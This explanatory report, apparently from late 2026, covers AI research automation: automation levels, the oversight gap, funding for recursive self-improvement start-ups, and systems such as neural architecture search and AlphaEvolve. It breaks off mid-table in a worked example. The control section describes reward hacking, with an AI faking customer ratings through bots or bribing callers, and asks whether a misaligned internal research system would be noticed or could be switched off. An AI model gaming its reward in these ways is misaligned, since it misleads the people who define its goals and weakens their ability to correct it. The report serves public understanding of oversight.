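# Companies building AI that builds AI, and what it means for human oversight

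## What it means for AI to build AI, and for people to oversee it

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of developing AI: coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, now give much of this work to their own models, and some newer companies exist mainly to automate the rest. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that humans drove every step for most of the field's history. As people hand over more of the steps, it becomes less clear how much they still understand and control the process that produces AI systems and the decisions those systems go on to make.

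### How a lab makes a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A lab sets these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand.

To build a model, staff first gather text, code and images, remove low-quality material, and increasingly add material generated by other models. Next comes pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. This can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so the lab makes it usable through post-training. This includes further training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes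 more likely to repeat what scored well. The lab then evaluates what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and releases it if satisfied with the results. A model is deployed when it is in use, whether by customers or inside the company, and labs often use a model internally before releasing it.

Real development doesn't follow that order so neatly. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI considered sorting research tasks by stage of model development for *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), but decided against it, partly because a task like writing experiment code occurs at every stage.

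An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Software around the model gives it a goal. The model writes out an action, such as a command to run, and the software carries it out and returns the output. The model then chooses its next action, and this loop can repeat for hours. Anthropic's essay describes how this changed daily work at the company. Staff used early chatbots to write short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. Coding agents came next and could edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

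### The four stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages, roughly following *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which draws on interviews with researchers about their work.

Researchers have to choose which ideas to try, such as testing whether a new technique improves performance, why a model behaves oddly, or how it would do on a new test. Automating this stage means that AI generates, filters and ranks the ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standardised tests), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two written ideas is a much narrower task than deciding what a lab should spend the next year on, though. Owen's interviewees thought engineering would be easier to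 automate than generating ideas. If AI made all the choices about which ideas to try, people would lose their most direct say in what kind of systems get built.

Designing an experiment means turning the idea into something a computer can run, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating datasets. Coding agents have made the most visible progress here. Datasets get less attention but matter at least as much for oversight, because when one model writes another's training data, a flaw in the first can end up in the second without any person having read the text that carried it.

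Running an experiment is sometimes as simple as starting the code, but for large training runs, researchers must spread the work over many machines and watch for problems. Chan and colleagues describe this monitoring as relying on rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions. Automating it would mean giving AI agents permission to stop, restart and alter very expensive jobs, including when nobody is at work. When Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026, there was little data on how well AI did this.

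The last step is analysis. AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across runs. With full automation, the AI also explains what happened, and people rely on that explanation both to pick the next ideas and to judge whether a model is fit for release. Chan and colleagues expect the human share of the work to shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly.

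A lab can automate any of these stages a little or a lot. A researcher can use a model just to suggest hypotheses, or teams of AI systems can carry out the whole pipeline.

### Levels of automation

Measuring how much of AI research is automated requires a scale. Epoch AI based its approach on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation task by task. The entry closest to a frontier lab researcher includes tasks as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", so Denain, Kwon and Ho wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. They rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 and labels the grades AL0 to AL5, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

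One group of tasks on the list involves monitoring runs, catching problems and getting the runs working again. Suppose a training run keeps crashing overnight. The right-hand column below illustrates how the repair might go at each level.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, in brief | The crashing run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the error logs, guesses at a cause, tests the guess and restarts the run. |
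| AL1 | Marginal: occasionally convenient, with no change in how the work happens or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means, then carries on as before. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while the human mostly drives and reviews everything | A model reads the logs and notices that every crash follows the same operation. The engineer chooses the tests, writes most of the fix and reads every line. |
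| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while the human makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer tells an agent to compare failing machines with healthy ones, settles on a cause, then tells the agent to write a patch for it and test the patch. |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the human supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks the agent to stop the crashes. The agent finds the cause, writes and tests a patch and explains it. The engineer approves the restart. |
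| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, repairs it and restarts the run. The engineer may find a note in the morning. |

Anthropic's essay describes a real case of this kind, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. The essay doesn't grade the episode, but it looks like AL4 because the engineer supplied the problem and Claude worked out the method.

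The border between AL3 and AL4 is blurry. According to 吕, Anthropic concedes that the line is subjective and that comparing labs would require a common method and outside verification. For example, an engineer who gives one broad instruction and then steps in five times has done something between directing and supervising, so two honest raters could classify the work differently. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its own ratings are subjective.

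A more important limitation for oversight is that the scale mostly measures who does the work and records little about how well anyone checks it. An AL4 patch gets the same grade whether an engineer spends an hour reading it or approves it in four seconds, although the second case is effectively AL5.

### Recursive self-improvement and its weaker relatives

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea further in the 2000s and 2010s.

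The term is used loosely. Anthropic's essay applies it to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Scientific American, reporting on the essay, wrote of systems that build their successors "with little human input". If a handful of people at a lab still chose the goals, its system would fit Scientific American's wording but not Anthropic's. Neither wording requires the successor to be better at AI research than its maker, but the idea of a runaway process depends on that improvement. Without it, systems could keep building successors without the process speeding up.

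People also use the same name for several weaker things. The most common is AI that writes code for engineers. A person decides what to build, a model writes much of the code, and the lab then trains its next model through the usual process. This may speed the lab up a great deal, and the better model that results may speed it up again. That is a kind of loop, but people are involved at every step.

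AI that tunes another model goes a step further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a separate target model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the benchmark scores and tried again. The agents carried out the whole research cycle, but Chen and colleagues had decided in advance which faults to work on and how to score success, and the model that improved was not the one doing the research. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), opens with the phrase "As AI begins to build itself", which overstates the scale of the experiment. Neural architecture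 search, an older technique in which software tries many network designs and keeps the best, also belongs in this category.

To build a whole successor, an AI system would have to assemble the data, run pretraining and post-training, evaluate the result and decide that it was good enough. The new model would then have to do all of this again. In Epoch AI's terms, that means roughly AL5 on every task that matters. It is uncertain which tasks those are. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of today's human tasks would miss it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

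When a company says its AI improves itself, a good first check is whether the improved system also carries out the next round of improvement. In most of the cases above, it does not.

### Human oversight and the oversight gap

According to Chan and colleagues, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it so that it produces what they want, for example by reviewing AI-written output for errors. Someone can have understanding or control without the other. A researcher who understands an experiment perfectly but never looks at what the agents changed is not overseeing it. A manager who approves every change but couldn't explain any of them has some control, but it is hardly informed.

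They then separate how much oversight a process needs (oversight demand) from how much it actually gets. The difference is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity, meaning expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, does not appear in the formula. It limits how much oversight an organisation can achieve, but the organisation may do much less because checking costs money, or through negligence. Suppose agents propose 200 changes a week that deserve a careful reading, and the team has the time and skill to read 150 but reads only 60. The gap is 140 changes. Hiring more reviewers would cover the 50 that exceed the team's capacity. The other 90 go unread because of a decision or a habit.

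In practice, nobody can measure demand for oversight this precisely. Oversight slows research and costs money, so people who weigh those drawbacks differently will disagree about how much a process needs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and look at changes in demand instead of its absolute level. Whether the gap at some lab is "large" is therefore partly a value judgement, but evidence can show whether it is growing. One measure they propose is the share of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each piece received. If that share rises while the amount of checking stays the same, the process needs more oversight than before. Automation could narrow or widen the gap, since it can give researchers more time for checking but also more work to check.

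### Control over the making and control over the decisions

The definitions above concern the research process. Once a system is in use, there is also the matter of who controls what it decides.

When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, control over how the model is made belongs to whoever picks the training data, decides which behaviour to reward, sets the tests and approves the release. Control over the model's decisions in use depends on other things, such as whether a loan officer sees a refusal before it takes effect and can find out the reason, overturn it or switch the system off. The bank may have a lot of control over how the model is used and none over how it is made. The lab that built the model usually chose everything about the training but doesn't see any of the loans.

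Careful oversight of a model's training does not make up for weak oversight of its decisions, or vice versa. A loan officer who reviews refusals one at a time may never notice a slight bias that the model picked up in training, and could not remove it anyway. A lab that trains the model carefully still cannot foresee every applicant.

Inside a lab, the two kinds of control overlap. An agent that repairs a crashing training run is a deployed system, and when it changes a setting, it is also helping to make the next model. If nobody checks the change, people lose a little control over both the agent and the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, treats the amount of research that AI performs and the oversight of agents' actions as separate quantities to report. They need to be separate because two labs could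 automate the same share of their research when only one of them checks what its agents do.

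## Which companies are paying for it, and how much

Start-ups and large AI companies both pay to automate AI research. The start-ups raise money from outside investors and usually announce how much. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fund the work from their own budgets and don't publish what it costs, though they probably spend far more.

*半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts more than $3 billion of investment in companies pursuing recursive self-improvement in the six months to mid-October 2026, and more than $5 billion since January. The count is incomplete. Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop, Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil account for nearly all of the six-month figure. Mirendil has since raised another $1 billion.

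### What the start-ups want to build

Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, has the most literal plan for building AI that builds AI. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, founded it with seven others from labs such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. It made its public debut on May 13, when it announced that it had raised over $650 million, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). In a July press release from Amazon (2026), Socher explained his reasoning: "AI is code, and AI can code". He argues that a company that gets AI to build AI properly can automate the scientific method.

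GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, co-led the investment. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. The first goal is a system as capable as "50,000 PhDs", working on the science of AI. The founders then want to apply it to drugs, batteries and fusion power.

Mirendil wants to sell research automation to organizations outside the biggest AI labs. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, met at Google and later moved to Anthropic, which they left in December 2025. According to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026), the company's pitch is that the biggest labs use AI to build AI in-house, while their terms of service stop outsiders from doing the same. Mirendil would offer a platform that does the work of an AI researcher, from designing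 experiments to running the next round of training. A university biology lab could then build a model for finding drug targets without hiring a machine-learning team. *Investing in Mirendil*, a post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives a similar reason for backing the company: scientists and other specialists will need tools to do "real model work themselves". When Mirendil (2026) announced its second funding round in November, it again said it wanted to make frontier AI research accessible to every scientist and engineer.

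Discovery Loop began in August 2026, when Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist of Google DeepMind, left Google with three other senior engineers and researchers. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) says the company's goal is AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, the company plans to have agents run thousands of experiments in parallel, starting with its own machine-learning research. Dean uses milder language than Socher and doesn't mention superintelligence, but both companies begin by automating their own research. More than 200 individuals also invested in Discovery Loop, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

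Ricursive Intelligence, spelled with an "i", is a separate company that applies the idea to hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) mistakenly calls it "Recursive" at one point. While at Google, its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, created AlphaChip, an AI system that helps lay out computer chips. In *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of their investors, they argue that chip design is now the critical bottleneck for AI progress because a new chip typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If AI could design chips quickly, better chips would train better models, which could then design better chips. Ricursive's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirms the terms of its January round.

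Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting with its own research. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is developing new learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, with small teams and capable agents doing work that once took whole organisations. Sacra's company profile, *Core Automation*, lists Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel among its first investors. A much smaller firm, Autoscience, raised $14 million in a round led by General Catalyst for a "virtual AI laboratory" that invents specialised machine-learning models.

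The table covers the American start-ups that have raised at least $100 million.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | January 2026 | $300 million | $4 billion | Lightspeed | Use AI to design the chips that AI runs on | Latham & Watkins |
| Core Automation | By May 2026 | $100 million | $1 billion | None disclosed | Build a highly automated AI lab, starting with its own research | Sacra |
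| Recursive | May 2026 | Over $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV, Greycroft | Build AI that improves itself, then apply it to other sciences | Wilson Sonsini |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins | Sell automated AI research to outside organisations | Dina |
| Mirendil | November 2026 | $1 billion | Not announced | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital | As in June | Mirendil |
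| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not announced | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Automate experiments in machine learning, then science and engineering | Dean |

Outside the United States, Huxiu counts Ineffable Intelligence. David Silver, a core developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started it with $1.1 billion, and the British government's sovereign AI fund was among the investors. Chinese funding rounds are smaller. 超衍智能 (Chaoyan), founded in June 2026, raised nearly 400 million yuan (just under $60 million) within three months. The founders of Chaoyan and 元环智能 (Yuanhuan) are both assistant professors at Tsinghua University, whereas the American founders mostly come from big company labs. The state-backed Shanghai Future Industry Fund invested in both companies and in a third, 日行迹智能 (Rixingji). The search company Baidu later bought into Rixingji in a deal worth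 1 billion yuan.

### How far to trust the valuations

Some of the most widely repeated valuations come from unnamed sources. Rojas (2026) points out in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that Mirendil left its valuation out of its November announcement. The usual figure of $5 billion comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report is cited in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Estimates of Discovery Loop's valuation differ by a factor of five. According to Stanciuc, Business Insider reported talks at around $10 billion in August. Huxiu wrote in October that the company was seeking another round at $50 billion.

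Core Automation is a similar case. Axios (2026) reported in August, citing a securities filing, that the company was seeking up to $500 million more. Sacra puts the valuation under discussion in May at about $4 billion. Companies don't always raise the money they seek, so neither number belongs in a total of funds raised.

Even an announced valuation is easy to misread. Ricursive's $4 billion is "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. Investors paid $300 million for 7.5% of the company, and the valuation applies the same price to the 92.5% that wasn't part of the deal. Ricursive had launched less than two months earlier with $35 million at a valuation of $750 million, according to VKTR, so there had been little time to learn whether its method works.

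### What the large companies spend

OpenAI has the clearest public goals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company planned to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. OpenAI also set a nearer-term goal of building an "automated research intern", and said in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that it had done so. That was OpenAI's own judgment, and "intern" has no agreed technical meaning.

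OpenAI has also advertised for a specialist in preventing risks from self-improving systems, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), a July article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, described the advertisement, in which OpenAI warned that "we may need to scale rapidly to address these problems quickly".

Google's public statements are less definite. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told Axios in January 2026 that the company was exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends. This is related to recursive self-improvement but weaker, since a model can learn from use without designing its successor. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has reportedly described gains in coding as a path to "AI takeoff", according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). The same article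 quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a roughly 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, some system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. His forecast doesn't commit Anthropic to building such a system.

Chinese companies have been more willing to use the name. Huxiu describes a run of announcements between July and September 2026:

- Tencent released Hyra-1.0, which it calls a research agent capable of recursive self-improvement.
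- ByteDance's Seed team published three papers under a project called "Self-Developing Agents".
- Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, described the company's first engineering work in the area.
- Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said recursive self-improvement was the technical path to superintelligence and that the team behind its Qwen models was exploring it.
- Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models and called them a key step on the same path.

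DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts models that develop the next generation of models last in a sequence of four steps, after written reasoning, general-purpose agents and continual learning. Huxiu estimates that the industry is between the second and third steps. If that's right, Alibaba and Xiaomi are describing what they are working towards more than a system they have.

Sakana AI, a smaller company in Tokyo, set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026. Its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lays out a path from models designed for use as agents, through an automated scientist, to agents that write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on. Sakana gives no budget, but argues that all of this is possible with modest computing power. As evidence it cites ShinkaEvolve, its earlier system for finding better programs, which solved complex optimisation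 problems with only 150 samples. If Sakana is right, spending would be a poor guide to which company builds such agents first.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish no figure for what they spend on automating their own research, and Huxiu's survey gives none for any of the large Chinese companies. The closest available figure is OpenAI's estimate of what its median researcher's daily AI use would cost at list prices, which leaves out, among other things, the cost of the staff who build the research systems. A report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Axios, concluded that policymakers lack reliable information about the automation of AI research and depend too heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The report favours targeted reporting requirements but warns that badly designed ones could backfire.

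Two labs could honestly publish very different totals for what they spend on automating AI research, because each would first have to decide what to count. If an agent runs fifty experiments overnight and a person might have run ten of them anyway, a lab could count the whole computing bill or only the part for the other forty. It would also have to decide how much of a coding assistant's cost to include when an engineer uses it to improve a training method in the morning and to fix the billing system in the afternoon.

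The compute contracts at least give a sense of scale. Sherwood News' *OpenAI inks $38 billion deal with Amazon for compute* describes an agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that is more than ninety times the size of Recursive's agreement with AWS. The Information puts Anthropic's compute deals over eleven months at $517 billion. The funding rounds in the table total about $3.5 billion, less than 1% of that. Most of the contracted compute will go to serving customers and ordinary model training, so the contracts don't show how much these companies spend on automating research. But if Anthropic devoted even 1% of its contracted compute to automated research, it would spend more than all the start-ups in the table raised in those rounds.

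### What investors are betting on

Funding is decent evidence of what investors believe, although a high valuation doesn't mean they expect success. Jeff Clune, one of Recursive's co-founders, told Schlak he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Take the lower number, and suppose success would make Recursive worth $50 billion while failure would make it worth nothing. The company would then be worth $5 billion on average, slightly above its valuation in May, even though it would fail nine times out of ten. (Clune's odds are for anyone building such a system, so Recursive's own chances should be lower. On the other hand, $50 billion may be a low guess for the prize.)

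State investors may have motives besides profit. Huxiu quotes the Zhongguancun Science City fund in Beijing, one of Chaoyan's backers, describing recursive self-improvement as the key path to the next generation of AI. Such a fund may be willing to invest to help China gain a place in a new field, even if the company never makes much money.

Some of the investors also sell the chips and computing power these companies need. Nvidia has put money into Recursive, Mirendil, Ricursive and Core Automation, and its rival AMD has put money into Recursive. Alphabet, which rents out computing power and designs its own AI chips, has backed Recursive through GV, Mirendil through Google, and Discovery Loop directly. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Mirendil has a multi-year agreement to use Google's chips and Nvidia's infrastructure, so some of the money will return to the investors as sales.

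This makes the investment weaker evidence of confidence in the technology. If a chipmaker puts $50 million into a start-up, which then buys $200 million of its chips, half of it profit, the chipmaker comes out $50 million ahead even if its shares in the start-up end up worthless. The Next Web interprets Nvidia's and AMD's involvement in Recursive partly as a sign that they see a future customer for their chips.

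Supplier money can't explain the whole boom. Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and most of the other lead investors don't sell chips, and they lose their money if the companies fail. Recursive's largest known contract is with Amazon, and Forkast reports that the deal involves no equity.

### What the money buys

Recursive's AWS contract is the clearest example of what a start-up can do with this kind of funding. On July 28, the company agreed to spend $410 million over several years running its automated research system on AWS. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) notes that this was roughly two-thirds of everything the company had raised, when it employed about 25 people. Socher explained that "it's less about headcount and more about agent count". He expects this to be one of the smallest compute deals the company signs in the next few years.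 Jason Bennett, an AWS executive, said in the same announcement that self-improving AI creates "compounding demand for compute", because each experiment suggests another.

The money can pay for a great many experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that they will lead anywhere. Sceptics point out that most of these companies had nothing to sell when they raised the money. Recursive had no product when it announced its $4.65 billion valuation. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B valuation tests investor faith in AI-designed chips* likewise criticises Ricursive for having no commercial chip at the time of its January round, and says its investors "are buying a thesis". Huxiu adds that no company has yet made the full loop work.

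Some investors say these companies shouldn't be judged by their products. One told Huxiu that research may itself be the product once AI helps create stronger AI. The Next Web describes Recursive's bet in similar terms, and contrasts it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make their money selling models and access to them. If automated research turned out to be only moderately useful, a big lab would still have a somewhat better model to sell, while a start-up that had promised its investors self-improving AI would be in more trouble.

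The complaint that these companies have no products is also becoming outdated. By early December, Recursive had released Flint, an open coding model with 40 billion parameters, which Socher said people could run on their own laptops. Mirendil is letting invited users try Lor, its platform for running hundreds of agents, for free. Discovery Loop is sharing early results with a small group of companies. None of this shows that anyone will pay, and a coding model doesn't prove that an AI system can build its successor. Recursive has also announced benchmark records, but these are a much smaller achievement than that would be.

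Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford before joining OpenAI, raises a more technical objection. Yang told Schlak in June that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A system that can't evaluate whether its last change helped may stall after one round. More computing power alone doesn't fix this, since it mostly produces more results to judge.

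### What founders say about control

Socher told Fortune in December that his company has enough control because "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the AI improves itself. He then gave an example that shows how hard defining a reward can be (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the service line and leave top ratings. If the company insists on real customers, the AI might give each caller a $1,000 gift certificate. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is for. In both cases people defined the reward but had to look at the result to see the problem.

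Socher also sees the market as a safeguard, arguing that a company that spends billions on a fundamentally misaligned AI will turn it off. Lichtenberg adds that this assumes the AI can be turned off. It also assumes that somebody notices the misalignment. Customers may notice a bad chatbot, but a research system that runs inside the company has no customers, so the staff would have to catch the fault themselves.

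Discovery Loop has few staff to check its AI's work. Dean writes that its team of 43 had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops by the start of December, or over a hundred per person. A single loop may be a tiny change that software can test automatically, in which case reading every one would waste time. But Dean doesn't say in the post how many a person checked.

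## Systems that have designed or improved other AI systems

The improvement loops that Dean counts at Discovery Loop have predecessors going back about ten years. In all of them, software produces candidate designs, a test scores them, and a rule picks which ones to build on. In early systems, people defined a set of possible designs and the software chose from it. In recent systems, a language model can write any code, and in one case it also picks the research question. People have handed over more and more of these choices, but they still mostly decide how to score the results.

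### Neural architecture search and chip layouts

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which. A string of numbers can describe an architecture, so a network that predicts strings can propose designs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) built such a network at Google and called it the controller. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picked the number of filters and their height and width. Filters are small pattern detectors that the layer slides across the image. The software then built and trained the proposed "child" network, and used its accuracy on images held back from training as the controller's reward.

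The controller has its own parameters, written θ, and the aim is to adjust them so that its designs score higher on average. Ordinary training doesn't work here, because there is no smooth path from the child's accuracy back to the controller's choices. Zoph and Le used a rule called REINFORCE, which estimates the direction to move θ from a batch of *m* designs, each made up of *T* choices:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{(t-1):1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

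*P* is the probability that the controller makes choice *a_t*, given the choices before it. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes the choice more likely. *R_k* is the reward for design *k*, and *b* is a running average of recent rewards. If that average is 0.80, a design that earns 0.83 makes every choice in it slightly more likely, with a weight of 0.03, while one that earns 0.78 makes every choice in it slightly less likely, with a weight of 0.02. The rule gives the same weight to the good and bad choices within a design, so it takes many designs to distinguish them.

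This meant the search needed a lot of computing power. One hundred copies of the controller each had eight networks in training at a time, with one graphics chip (GPU) per network, or 800 in all. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, puts the duration at two weeks, which comes to about 270,000 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the controller tried 12,800 designs. Its best family of networks reached an error rate of 3.65%, slightly better than an earlier human design built along similar lines, although another human design in Zoph and Le's comparison reached 3.46%.

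Zoph and Le defined the space of possible designs. In the basic version, the controller had four options each for filter height, filter width and number of filters, or 64 combinations per layer. A fifteen-layer network therefore has more than 10^27 possible versions, before counting the optional connections between distant layers. Every version is a stack of the same kind of layer, though. They also had the designs start with six layers and grow by two after every 1,600 attempts, and they tuned the winning design's training settings afterwards.

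Later work mostly reduced the computation needed for the search. The ENAS method, for example, shared parameters among candidate models instead of training each one from scratch.

Google applied a similar approach to the chips that AI runs on. AlphaChip, which Goldie and Mirhoseini worked on before they founded Ricursive, places the large blocks of a chip on a grid one at a time, and its reward falls as the wiring gets longer and more congested. Engineers design the blocks. In a 2021 paper in Nature, the team reported layouts that matched or beat human ones and took under six hours to produce, and Google has since used the method on several generations of its AI chips. Other chip designers dispute how good it is. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better.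 Google replied that the group had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Both would hurt a method that learns from experience, so the rebuilt version wasn't a fair test of the original. But Google's use of AlphaChip shows only that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, not that older techniques would have done worse.

### AlphaEvolve

A language model can write any program, so people don't have to list its options in advance. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) introduced an agent that uses Google's Gemini models to improve code through a process loosely modelled on evolution.

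A user has to supply three things before it can start, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes one application of the system. They are instructions, a working program to begin from, and an evaluator, meaning a piece of software that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
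2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program, checks that it works and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

Besides ranking programs by score, the database can keep separate populations that evolve independently, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A search that kept only the current leader would discard mediocre programs that may be one change away from being much better.

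The clearest case of AI speeding up its own development is AlphaEvolve's improvement to a kernel, a short program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. A 1% saving is still valuable because the computing bill is so large, and Google DeepMind says the automated search took days where experts would have needed weeks.

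Other results saved Google money without changing the models. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming AI chip. VentureBeat reports that chip designers checked the change for correctness before accepting it.

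People can stay in control of this kind of work relatively easily. The new circuit has to produce the same outputs as the old one, and software can verify that even if nobody understands how the model arrived at the idea. AlphaEvolve's output is ordinary code that an engineer can read. Deciding beforehand what to ask for is harder. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours, and in about 20% of cases the system improved on the best known solution. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Many of these became apparent only after the experts saw what the system did without them.

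Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) describes a newer system that writes kernels for Google's AI chips, either autonomously or with a person in the loop. Across eight kernels in production use, its versions averaged 2.32 times the speed of human-written ones.

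In a November 2026 interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term in its weaker sense, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

### One round, step by step

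Suppose an engineer wants to train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time. The current training script, A, takes 100 seconds. A language model will write new versions of it, and the two best scripts will advance to the next round.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach 80% accuracy on 1,000 test questions in as few seconds as possible | The engineer |
| Starting point | Script A, which takes 100 seconds | The engineer |
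| Scoring rule | Reject any script that crashes or misses 80%, then rank the rest by time | The engineer |
| Generate | The model writes four variants: B, C, D and E | The model |
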